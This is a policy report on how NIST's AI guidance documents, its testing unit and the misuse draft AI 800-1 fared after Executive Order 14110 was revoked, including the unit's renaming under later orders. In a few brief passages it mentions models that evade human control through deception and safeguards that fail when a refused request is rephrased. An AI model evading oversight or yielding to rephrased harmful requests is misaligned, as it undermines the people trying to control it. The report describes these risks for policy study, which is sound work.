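# NIST's AI guidance and model-testing agreements after the revocation of Executive Order 14110

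## What the order asked of NIST and what its revocation changed

Executive Order 14110 (EO 14110) was President Joe Biden's main directive on artificial intelligence. Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. In those fifteen months, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, did much of the work the order called for. It published two finished guides, one on the risks of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) and one on building such systems securely. It also issued a draft on how developers can keep powerful models from being misused. A new unit inside NIST, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), assembled a consortium of outside organisations and signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models.

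The revocation by itself withdrew none of this. The reasons are mostly legal, and they begin with the sort of agency NIST is.

### An agency that cannot give orders

NIST calibrates instruments, supplies reference materials, runs a national database of software vulnerabilities and writes technical guidelines. It is not a regulator and cannot fine an AI company, license a product or keep a model off the market, so a developer may follow all, some or none of a NIST guideline. A guideline becomes binding only when Congress writes it into a statute, a regulator adopts it in a rule, or a government or private customer requires it in a contract.

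In its October progress summary, *Carrying Out Executive Order 14110* (2024), NIST encouraged developers and users to review its guidelines, use them and send in comments for possible revision. It described the draft on misuse as a set of voluntary best practices.

### The tasks in section 4.1

Section 4.1(a) of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to complete a set of tasks. Two specific tasks were to write companions to existing NIST frameworks. One was a generative-AI companion to the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide from January 2023 that organizes AI risk management under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The other was a companion to the Secure Software Development Framework, adding practices for generative AI and for "dual-use foundation models", a term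 the order defined.

The remaining tasks were looser. NIST had to launch an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, especially those that could cause harm in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. It had to set guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers to find flaws, and to develop or coordinate guidelines on assessing and managing the safety of dual-use foundation models. It also had to help make test environments available, working with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation.

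NIST produced finished documents for the specific tasks and mostly drafts, software and programmes for the looser ones. In July 2024 it published the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), the secure development profile (SP 800-218A) and a plan for global engagement on AI standards. On 26 July, the deadline, it also released the misuse draft (AI 800-1) and Dioptra, free software for measuring how attacks degrade an AI system's performance. NIST also counted two earlier launches towards the evaluation tasks: a generative-AI challenge in April 2024 and ARIA, a programme for testing AI in its social setting, in May.

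The definition of a dual-use foundation model has had a longer life than the order, because SP 800-218A and AI 800-1 both carry the term in their titles. Under section 3(k) a model had to meet all of these conditions:

- Its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, meaning that the model learns by predicting parts of the data from other parts, without human labels.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its outputs.
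- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs at a high level, or somebody could easily modify it to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; carrying out powerful cyberattacks by automatically discovering and exploiting software vulnerabilities; and evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

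A model with safeguards could still meet the definition. For example, a model that could help build a weapon counted even if its developer had trained it to refuse such requests. The wording about easy modification matters most for models whose parameters anyone can download, since users can retrain them. The size condition excluded small models, even those with the same dangerous capabilities.

### How the revocation worked

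An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. Its legal authority comes from the Constitution or from powers that Congress has delegated to the president, and a later president can cancel it with another order. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked EO 14110 and dozens of other Biden measures through EO 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. Agencies then had no duty to start or finish anything under EO 14110, but what they had already done stayed in place.

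Trump turned to those remains three days later, in EO 14179. Section 2 made it US policy to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI. Section 5 then ordered a review, whose wording CustomsMobile, a site that mirrors the US Code and its notes, reproduces. It ran in steps:

1. Three presidential advisers (for science and technology, for AI and crypto, and for national security) had to work with agency heads to identify actions taken under EO 14110 that "are or may be inconsistent with, or present obstacles to" the new policy.
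2. The head of each agency concerned had to "suspend, revise, or rescind" those actions, or propose doing so, as far as the law allowed.
3. Where that took time, officials had to grant every exemption available in the meantime.

Section 5 makes sense only if actions taken under the revoked order were still in effect, because otherwise there would have been nothing to suspend. It also fits binding rules much better than NIST's guides, which are advice and so require no exemptions.

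No known public result of the review names a NIST document. EO 14179 did cite two White House budget office memoranda by number, both of which governed federal agencies' own use and purchase of AI, and it gave that office 60 days to revise them. The administration's clearest public instruction about a NIST text came later and separately, in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, which called for revising the AI RMF and so presupposed keeping it.

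Section 5 gave the administration an explicit way to withdraw NIST's guides, but nobody has publicly used it for that. This does not prove that the reviewers looked at the guides and approved them. They may have made decisions they never announced, or may not have reviewed voluntary texts at all.

### What NIST can do without an order

NIST's authority to write AI guidance comes from Congress. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in the last weeks of Trump's first term, added a section on AI to the statutes that govern NIST (15 U.S.C. 278h-1, as listed by CustomsMobile). Under that section, NIST supports technical standards and guidelines for trustworthy AI, and it must develop and periodically update a voluntary risk management framework. NIST published that framework, the AI RMF, nine months before Biden signed EO 14110.

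A companion to the AI RMF falls comfortably within the same authority, so NIST could have written the Generative AI Profile without an executive order, though perhaps later and with a different emphasis. Biden's order supplied the topics, the deadline and the urgency. Revoking it could not remove NIST's authority to do the work, because that authority did not come from the order.

A guide that NIST has already published stays on its website after the order is revoked, unless NIST withdraws or replaces it. The guide still has no legal effect of its own. Unfinished work is more vulnerable because revocation removes both the deadline and the requirement to produce a result, so whether a draft is completed depends only on the agency's own priorities.

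In Section 4.2 of EO 14110, by contrast, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence, and told the Secretary of Commerce to require information from companies. Any company developing a potential dual-use foundation model, or showing an intent to develop one, had to report its training plans, who held the model's parameters, how it protected them, and the results of its red-team tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the location and computing power of those clusters.

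Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. It also covered any computing cluster in a single data centre that was linked by connections of over 100 gigabits a second and had a theoretical maximum of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. At full capacity, a cluster at that threshold would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about eleven and a half days.

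Congress passed the Defense Production Act, but the president decided to apply it to AI developers, and a later president could reverse that decision. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to formalize the reporting but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order. The revocation also ended the instruction to collect reports.

This duty was also the only part of EO 14110 that gave NIST's advice some binding force. Companies had to report how their models performed in red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST", so NIST's otherwise voluntary guidance would have set the terms of those reports. After the order was revoked on 20 January 2025, any NIST guidance on red-teaming was entirely voluntary.

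In June 2026, Trump issued EO 14409, which includes some tasks similar to those in EO 14110, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The newer order creates a category of "covered frontier models" and aims to expand voluntary national-security oversight of them. It does not require formal licensing or advance government clearance.

### Three names for one unit

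The AI Safety Institute survived the revocation for much the same reason as the guides. The Commerce Department announced the institute in November 2023, days after Biden signed EO 14110, and gave it much of the order's work on advanced models. But the order assigned that work to the Secretary of Commerce and NIST and did not mention an institute, so revoking the order did not abolish the institute.

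The institute was set up to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, and to give researchers places to study emerging risks. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and presented CAISI as the AI industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. CAISI was also to examine AI systems from rival countries and resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

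The mission changed, but it still included testing. CAISI was to reach voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate models for national security risks, and the department gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. These overlap heavily with the first two dangers in EO 14110's definition of a dual-use foundation model. The third danger, a model's evasion of human control, had no direct counterpart among the examples.

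The unit was renamed for a second time in autumn 2026, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name dropped "AI", after the 2025 renaming had dropped "Safety".

### Why NIST's pages now read "super intelligence"

The newest name reflects EO 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which Trump signed on 29 September 2026. Federal agencies must now use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material. *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026) quotes a further clause under which the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms.

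EO 14434 defines "superintelligence" using an existing statute, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), whose text the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces: a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. This definition covers spam filters as well as the most capable chatbots, whereas the technology industry typically uses the term for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains. EO 14110 used the same statutory definition for "artificial intelligence", so the 2023 and 2026 orders cover the same technologies under different names.

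The new vocabulary applies from the order's date onwards. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that earlier statutes, regulations, contracts and other documents keep their wording unless amended. The Generative AI Profile therefore keeps its title. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?* (2026), sees the practical difficulty as managing two vocabularies, which may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in every legal context.

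Agencies have applied the order unevenly. The State Department extended the new wording to emails, speeches and official titles but left legal language and historical records unchanged (DiMolfetta and Heckman 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*). The White House went further. According to Inside the Suits, its fact sheet referred to the previous administration's "SI policies", a phrase that administration never used. In December 2026, Giella still found both the old and new terms on the websites of the State and Energy departments.

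NIST is partway through replacing "AI" with "super intelligence". Its landing page *Super intelligence* (2017), which the agency revised the day after the order, has the new heading but lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" in its menu. Readers who look for "AI" in NIST's newer announcements may miss relevant work, and those who take "super intelligence" literally will think the agency has turned to machines that surpass people.

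The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and possible changes to the statutory definition of AI. Wiley Rein says such changes might affect laws including the National AI Initiative Act and the authorisations for NIST's AI standards work. Changing those laws would require an act of Congress.

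## The two finished guides: the Generative AI Profile and the secure development profile

The wording of both finished guides has not changed since July 2024. The broader one, the Generative AI Profile, is formally titled *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024). A NIST profile applies one of the agency's general frameworks to a particular setting or technology. This one describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and suggests actions against them. NIST counted "just over 200 actions" in its announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*.

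### The 12 risks

These are NIST's names for the risks, with a short explanation of each:

1. **CBRN Information or Capabilities:** easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. **Confabulation:** false content that a system presents with confidence, commonly known as hallucination.
3. **Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content:** threats, incitement, and advice on self-harm or crime.
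4. **Data Privacy:** leaks of personal information, or correct guesses at it.
5. **Environmental Impacts:** the energy use and carbon emissions of training and running models.
6. **Harmful Bias or Homogenization:** amplified stereotypes, worse performance for some groups or languages, and overly uniform output.
7. **Human-AI Configuration:** people trusting a system too much or too little, or becoming emotionally entangled with it.
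8. **Information Integrity:** false or misleading content at scale, whether accidental or deliberate.
9. **Information Security:** easier cyberattacks, and new ways to attack AI systems themselves.
10. **Intellectual Property:** copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets.
11. **Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content:** including synthetic sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images of adults.
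12. **Value Chain and Component Integration:** data, models and software from outside suppliers that nobody has properly vetted.

NIST limited the list to risks for which it saw existing evidence and left out speculative risks that more advanced systems might pose. The list has no separate entry for a model evading human control, a danger that EO 14110 named.

NIST's passage on biological weapons relies on studies, now more than two years old, in which language models gave attackers little help beyond what a search engine offers. NIST limited that finding to the best models at the time, but it has not updated the passage.

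### How the actions are organised

The Generative AI Profile lists its actions in tables under the four functions of the AI RMF. Each action has an identifier made up of the function, the subcategory and a running number, so GV-1.3-002 is the second action under Govern 1.3. Each is also tagged with the risks it addresses.

| Function | Purpose | Suggested actions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set policies, roles and limits | 58 | Plan how to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk (GV-1.3-007) |
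| Map | Understand the system's context and possible effects | 39 | Document foreseeable illegal uses (MP-1.1-004) |
| Measure | Test and track the risks | 72 | Verify that fine-tuning has not weakened safety controls (MS-2.7-008) |
| Manage | Respond to the risks | About 40 | Keep incident response plans up to date (MG-2.3-001) |

The Generative AI Profile's coverage is uneven because NIST drew on a public working group that concentrated on four topics: governance, testing before deployment, disclosure of incidents, and content provenance (records of where content came from and how it has changed). Many AI RMF subcategories have no generative-AI actions. NIST told users to apply the general framework as well, and to decide which actions fit their role.

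### Working through one risk: confabulation

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment from statistical patterns in its training data. The result is often true, but the process doesn't guarantee it. NIST says errors are particularly likely in long answers to open-ended questions and in fields that need specialist knowledge. A model may also invent citations or reasoning that make a wrong answer look well supported. NIST gives the example of a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

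Suppose a hospital is considering software that writes such summaries. It could use the Profile like this:

1. Under Govern, it sets minimum performance thresholds and makes them part of the decision on whether to deploy (GV-1.3-002).
2. Under Map, it adopts and documents techniques for checking the facts in the summaries (MP-2.3-003).
3. Under Measure, it avoids judging the software on a few anecdotes (MS-2.5-001), verifies the sources that the software cites (MS-2.5-003) and tests it in realistic conditions (MS-4.2-002).
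4. Under Manage, it monitors whether its safeguards work, for instance through feedback from doctors (MG-1.3-002).

The hospital would have to choose the threshold in step 1 itself, since NIST gives no acceptable error rate. It would also miss one of the most useful suggestions, the fact-checking action, if it filtered the tables for Confabulation. NIST tagged that action with Information Integrity instead, and no action under Map has the Confabulation tag.

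### How SP 800-218A adds AI to a software framework

The other guide, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), is based on NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), which covers software of every kind. It keeps the structure of SSDF version 1.1 and adds what AI development needs. The SSDF has four groups of practices: preparing the organisation (PO), protecting the software (PS), producing well-secured software (PW) and responding to vulnerabilities (RV). Each practice breaks down into tasks.

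AI needs additional secure development practices because it blurs the line between code and data. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the parameters learned in training, so an attacker who corrupts the training data can change what the model does without touching the source code. Developers can also track versions of source code precisely, but the final weights exist only after training, and much of what went into them is hard to trace.

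Most of the additions are notes on existing tasks. The authors marked each as a recommendation, a consideration or plain information, and gave every task a high, medium or low priority. In a few places they wrote new tasks. The practice PW.3, on the integrity of data, is entirely new and contains three:

- **PW.3.1 (high priority):** analyse data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering before using it to train or test a model. Suggested methods include anomaly detection, filtering and having a person examine the data.
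- **PW.3.2 (medium):** track where the data came from, and record which data have no known origin.
- **PW.3.3 (medium):** include examples of attacks in the training and testing data, so that the model copes with them better.

Another new task, PS.1.3, is to protect the model's weights. Anyone who steals a copy of them gets the model without paying to train it. Booth and colleagues recommended keeping weights apart from training data, giving each person and program only the access it needs, and monitoring for changes. Depending on the risk, a developer might add encryption, digital signatures, a rule that several people must approve an action, or computers with no network connection. A note on a neighbouring task also suggests that developers consider barring all human access to the weights.

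The secure development profile covers developing models and building them into other software, but not running the finished system. It deals only with cybersecurity, so a developer could follow it closely and still produce a model that confabulates or infringes copyright. For those problems, Booth and colleagues referred readers to other NIST documents, including the Generative AI Profile.

### The revoked order in the text

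Both documents still cite EO 14110. The opening sentence of the Generative AI Profile (Autio, Schwartz et al., 2024) describes it as written "pursuant to" the order, and the abstract on NIST's publication page still used that wording in December 2025, eleven months after the revocation. SP 800-218A (Booth et al., 2024) mentions the order in its abstract and introduction. NIST's catalogue page for SP 800-218A still gave July 2024 as the publication date in May 2026.

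These citations have little practical effect. SP 800-218A names a 2014 information security statute as its authority, and its glossary reproduces the order's full definition of a dual-use foundation model, including the condition about dangerous abilities. The Profile's footnote quotes the conditions on training, size and breadth but omits that one, so a reader who relied on it would class almost any large general-purpose model as dual-use.

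### The instruction to revise the AI RMF

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 puts the greater pressure on the Profile. NIST reports in the online edition of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) that the plan tasked it with removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

The instruction names the AI RMF and does not mention the Profile. But a companion document can hardly keep whole chapters on subjects that its parent has dropped, and three of the 12 risks are exposed:

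- **Information Integrity** is the most direct match, because misinformation and disinformation are its subject. Of the 169 actions under Govern, Map and Measure, 59 carry this tag.
- **Harmful Bias or Homogenization** overlaps with the instruction on diversity, and 45 of the 169 actions carry its tag. Much of the content is about accuracy, however. A model that works badly in some dialects is a faulty product whatever one thinks of diversity policy.
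- **Environmental Impacts** discusses carbon emissions. Only four of the 169 actions carry its tag, so NIST could remove it with little disturbance to the rest.

NIST would not have to remove every action counted under Information Integrity. Many of them concern provenance, such as checking digital signatures or recording changes to a file, and would be just as useful against fraud, so NIST could keep most of those under a different heading. References to diversity also appear outside the chapter on bias. For example, the Profile reproduces an AI RMF subcategory that calls for teams to reflect demographic diversity.

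NIST has started revising the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) but is not known to have published any of the revision by December 2026. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page carried the notice "The AI RMF 1.0 is being revised" in June 2026, and the online edition listed a revised version as in progress in August. The 2023 text remains available, including an executive summary that discusses inequitable outcomes and harm to the planet.

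NIST is also still building on the AI RMF, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for another profile, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The page with the concept note also listed the Generative AI Profile but mentioned no new edition. If NIST finishes revising the AI RMF before it updates the Profile, the Profile will for a time quote subcategories from a superseded version. SP 800-218A would also need review, because its tables link many tasks to numbered parts of the AI RMF.

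### A new version of the parent software framework

The SSDF, the framework on which SP 800-218A is based, is being revised for unrelated reasons. In June 2025 Trump issued EO 14306 on cybersecurity, which called for an update of the SSDF. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) came out as a draft that December and adds two practices, one on continuous improvement (PO.6) and one on making software updates reliable (PS.4).

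Neither addition is specific to AI. The draft's change log lists no AI tasks moved into the general framework, and its reference list omits SP 800-218A. Most existing practices carry over, so the AI guide could still be used with version 1.2, but it would lack AI notes for the two new practices. Reliable updates matter for AI products because retraining a model can change its behaviour in ways customers don't expect.

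NIST said in a presentation on the update that it planned to publish the final version by 31 March 2026, but in mid-April its *Secure Software Development Framework* page still presented version 1.1 as final. The page also listed SP 800-218A without mentioning EO 14110.

NIST is also updating a taxonomy of attacks on AI that SP 800-218A cites. In a bulletin of 9 November, NIST (2026) announced a draft edition that uses the new "super intelligence" vocabulary and focuses on agentic systems, and invited comments until 18 December. The citations in SP 800-218A point to the earlier edition.

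Federal purchasing rules used to push software suppliers to follow the parent framework, the SSDF. Under a policy that began with a 2021 cybersecurity order, agencies had to obtain a signed form in which their suppliers attested that they followed practices derived from the SSDF, as Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form* explains. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the government-wide requirement through memorandum M-26-05. Each agency now decides what assurance it wants from suppliers and may still use the form.

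This change did less harm to SP 800-218A than to the SSDF. The government completed the form in March 2024, four months before SP 800-218A came out, so suppliers who signed it attested to general software practices and not to the protection of training data or weights. An agency that wants those protections can write them into its own contracts.

### The Texas defence

Texas law gives companies a legal reason to follow the Generative AI Profile. The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, such as encouraging self-harm or unlawfully discriminating against protected groups. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the most recent version of the Profile or another nationally or internationally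 recognised framework for managing AI risk.

If an internal review finds that one of a company's products breaks a prohibition and the attorney general sues, the company would have to show both that its review uncovered the violation and that it had been managing risk largely as NIST suggests. Following the Profile would help only with the second requirement. The company could use the Profile's identifiers to show which actions it had taken, for example by matching its deployment thresholds to GV-1.3-002 and its plan for halting a dangerous system to GV-1.3-007. It need not have carried out every action, because NIST says that not all of them apply to everyone, but a court would still have to decide how many are enough.

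The phrase "most recent version" ties the defence to whatever NIST publishes next. A shorter Profile without Information Integrity or Environmental Impacts would probably make the defence easier to claim, since a company that had followed the 2024 text would already have done most of what the new one suggested. If NIST added material, such as a chapter on AI agents, a company might have to update its procedures before it could rely on the defence again. A court might also have to decide which version governs a violation that began before the revision and was discovered after it.

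A revision of the AI RMF alone would not affect the Texas reference, because the statute names the Profile. But if NIST replaced the Profile with a "super intelligence" document under another name, lawyers could dispute whether it was a new version of the Profile. A company concerned about this could follow another recognised framework instead, which limits how much NIST's choices can disrupt the defence.

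The AI law Colorado passed in 2024 made the AI RMF itself one of the benchmarks for the risk programmes of companies that deploy high-risk systems. It also offered a defence to companies that found and cured a violation while following the framework's latest version. Under that wording, a rewritten AI RMF would have affected companies directly. Legislators postponed the law before it took effect and reopened debate on its contents, so the 2024 text shows how a state can use NIST's work but may not reflect companies' current duties in Colorado.

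### Whether anyone can test compliance

Laws like these are open to an objection also made to the guides themselves, that the actions are too general to test whether a company has complied. One action in the Profile is, in essence, to engage in threat modelling (GV-3.2-005). Either a one-hour meeting or a six-month study could satisfy it. The Profile is also demanding to use. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) observed that its actions are wide-ranging and may require experience in organisational governance and in designing and testing AI systems, which a small company may not have.

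The argument for general guidance is that risks differ between uses. An error rate that is tolerable in a tool for drafting advertisements could be lethal in one that summarises medical records, so a single federal threshold would not suit both. Booth and colleagues were open about choosing generality. They described their guide as a starting point, "not a checklist to follow", and expected users to weigh risk, cost and feasibility.

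They also described how general advice can become testable if a buyer and a developer agree in a contract which of them is responsible for each task and how each will attest to having done it. "Protect the weights" then becomes a promise to encrypt particular files and sign each release, which an auditor can check. This works well for companies that negotiate such terms. It helps much less in Texas, where the standard is substantial compliance with the Profile as a whole and no contract specifies the details.

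Evidence on adoption is patchy, partly because users of the guides do not have to report to anyone. NIST points to examples of organisations that build on the AI RMF, but examples cannot show how common the practice is or whether it reduces harm. For the software framework, NIST offers to list profiles that outside groups have written for their own fields, but it says on its page, last updated in April 2026, that it knows of none.

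## The unfinished draft on misuse of powerful models

The U.S. AI Safety Institute released a first draft of AI 800-1, NIST's guide to keeping powerful models from being misused, in July 2024. It released a longer second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked EO 14110. Comments closed on 15 March 2025. There is no sign of a final version as of December 2026, and NIST has given no known reason for the delay.

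### What the second draft covers

The draft covers the deliberate use of a model to help build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, to attack computer systems, or to make sexual images of children or of real adults who have not consented. It does not cover accidents or small specialised models, although the institute acknowledged that people can misuse many of those models too. The institute wrote the draft mainly for the company that first develops a model, because that company knows the most about the design and can act earliest.

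The guidelines consist of seven objectives and 20 practices. Each practice comes with recommendations and a list of records that a developer could keep or publish as evidence. All of it is voluntary, and a developer may substitute other practices. These are the objectives in order:

1. Identify potential misuse risk. Before training, the developer forecasts the model's abilities from similar models already in use (Practice 1.1), draws up "threat profiles" (1.2) and estimates the likelihood and impact of each (1.3). A threat profile sets out who might misuse the model, for what task, in what way and with what harm. If both a criminal gang and a foreign state might use a model to find software vulnerabilities, that makes two profiles.
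2. Plan to manage misuse risk. The developer matches the expected abilities to safeguards (2.1) and sets aside the time and resources to build them (2.2).
3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary. The developer assesses what an outsider or a malicious employee could do with a stolen copy (3.1) and maintains security to match (3.2). If a model is safe only while its weights stay secret, the developer should build it only after bringing the risk of theft down far enough.
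4. Measure misuse risk. The developer tests the model's abilities before release (4.1) and has a red team try to get past the safeguards (4.2).
5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployment. The developer installs safeguards in proportion to the risk (5.1), assesses the risk that remains (5.2), and considers changing or delaying the release if that is still too high (5.3). It may also leave a margin of safety, since attackers go on learning after a model comes out.
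6. Monitor and respond to misuse. The developer watches for misuse (6.1), prepares its response (6.2) and opens channels for reports (6.3). It also promises not to sue or ban researchers who act in good faith (6.4), and pays people who find flaws (6.5).
7. Disclose risk management practices. The developer publishes regular transparency reports (7.1), shares details with other firms (7.2) and reports incidents (7.3).

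The institute acknowledged that the underlying science is weak. It wrote that safeguards are often brittle, and that a model trained to refuse a harmful request will often comply if the user rephrases it. Realistically imitating an attacker can be dangerous or unethical. Good results on one test may also do little to predict performance on another, even a closely related one.

### Marginal risk

The institute asked developers to manage marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Suppose 100 novices attempt a difficult laboratory procedure with textbooks and a search engine, and 10 succeed. Another 100 also have the model, and 12 succeed. The model has raised the success rate by two percentage points, but a developer who looked only at the second group would also attribute to it the ten successes that would have happened anyway. If 40 people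 in the second group had succeeded, the model would have raised the rate by 30 points.

Under Practice 1.3, developers consider the success rate along with whether the model makes an attack cheaper or larger in scale, how many people might want to carry it out, and what other obstacles they face, such as getting the materials for a weapon even with perfect instructions.

The approach has a weak baseline because "existing tools" include other AI models. If each of six successive models adds five points to the success rate of the one before, the total rises by 30 points, although no developer added more than five. The institute told developers to update their estimates as the wider world changes, but the seven objectives do not tie the comparison to a fixed date or set of tools. A company whose model matches one that anybody can download has a good argument that its model adds almost nothing.

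### What the appendices are for

One appendix surveys ways of measuring misuse risk, from multiple-choice questions to experiments in a physical laboratory, and explains what each can establish. Cheap tests are mostly good for ruling out danger, because a model that fails an easy task will probably fail a harder one of the same kind. A pass shows only that the developer needs a more realistic and more expensive test.

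Two longer appendices apply the guidelines to chemical and biological misuse and to cyberattacks. The first helps developers work out which actors to worry about, from states with expert teams to individuals with little training, and which practical barriers a model might help them overcome. It gives government agencies a large role because they have threat information that companies lack. The institute warned in a footnote that some of the appendix's cross-references might not match the main text.

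### What commenters wanted and what they got

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The most consequential change in the second draft is to risk thresholds. Under Practice 2.1 of the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), organisations were to decide what level of misuse risk is unacceptable and define a threshold for every threat profile. Under Practice 2.1 of the second draft, they are to match abilities to safeguards, with their own "risk tolerances" as background. The institute also removed cancelling a risky release from the options, leaving only modifying or delaying it.

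The case for thresholds is that a limit fixed in advance is harder to loosen when a competitor is about to launch. The objection is that a threshold is only as good as the measurement a company compares with it. SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, raised a version of this objection, asking the institute to recognise how limited the measurement of misuse risk is and to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance exists. The institute conceded in a footnote that developers may be unable to meet some objectives fully given the present state of the science. Yet it removed the word "aspirational" from the first draft's definition of an objective.

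Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, cannot monitor what users do with a downloaded copy or take it back. The first draft warned in Practice 5.1 that sharing weights limits a developer's options for monitoring and response, so a company that released weights would have struggled to show that it met Objective 6. The second draft gives these companies more options. It suggests training methods that make safeguards harder to remove, a trial period of access through the developer's own servers before the weights are released, and cooperation with hosting platforms against versions built for misuse. Its emphasis on marginal risk also helps them.

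The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, reports that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. But the appendix on safeguards still states that a developer can do very little to reverse the release of model weights.

Other commenters found the scope too narrow. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) called for an incident-reporting mechanism and for attention to multi-agent systems, where misuse can cascade from one AI agent to the next. The institute largely met the first request. Practice 6.3, which had covered only reports from inside the company, now also covers reports from the public, and Practice 7.3 includes passing verified reports to incident databases. None of the 20 practices addresses cascades between agents.

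The institute also added a section on eight groups besides the original developer. Cloud companies, for example, can protect the weights they store, and app stores can set terms of use and report misuse. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed this guidance.

The last dispute is about elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities. A model that fails a test when asked a plain question may pass with better prompts, extra software or further training, so a tester who makes little effort will underestimate the danger. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked for fuller guidance on this, according to the news aggregator PulseAugur. In the first draft, the institute recommended testing systems "reasonably optimized" for the task. In the second, it told testers to maximise performance through prompts, supporting software and fine-tuning,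 but it still gave no way to tell when they had tried hard enough.

The second draft is weaker on independent testing. The institute first recommended relying on outside red teams with real independence from the developer, but later made independence one of several factors in choosing a team.

### After the comments closed

The consultation continued after the revocation. In March 2025 the institute received comments on the second draft from groups such as the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT (2025)) and the Institute for Security and Technology (IST (2025)). These comments do not seem to have led to anything further.

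NIST's own pages do not support the claim, made on some secondary sites, that the guide is final. In March 2026, the page for NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) still listed only the "Second Public Draft" and invited comments by a deadline that had passed a year earlier. NIST had last edited the page on 17 January 2025, so the listing suggests neglect more than a decision to keep the draft open. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), updated in March 2026, also treats the guide as a draft. It calls the guide an active initiative as of August 2025 but cites no new work on it.

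A change of priorities is one plausible explanation for the delay. The revocation removed the instruction to write the guidelines, and the AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave NIST a different job. A NIST post on measurement science cites the plan's charge to lead "the development of the science of measuring and evaluating AI models". Advice on how to run a test is closer to that task than advice on when a company should hold back a product.

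Because AI 800-1 is still a draft and appears abandoned, a company sued in Texas could cite it in its defence only if a court accepted it as a recognised framework.

### The narrower documents of 2026

The unit, by then called CAISI, continued the series without finishing the first document in it. On 30 January 2026 it released AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software runs and scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three parts: choosing benchmarks that suit the evaluation's purpose, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is meant for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, including those at companies that only buy or deploy them. It applies to any ability, harmful or not. CAISI took comments until 31 March 2026 and expected to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

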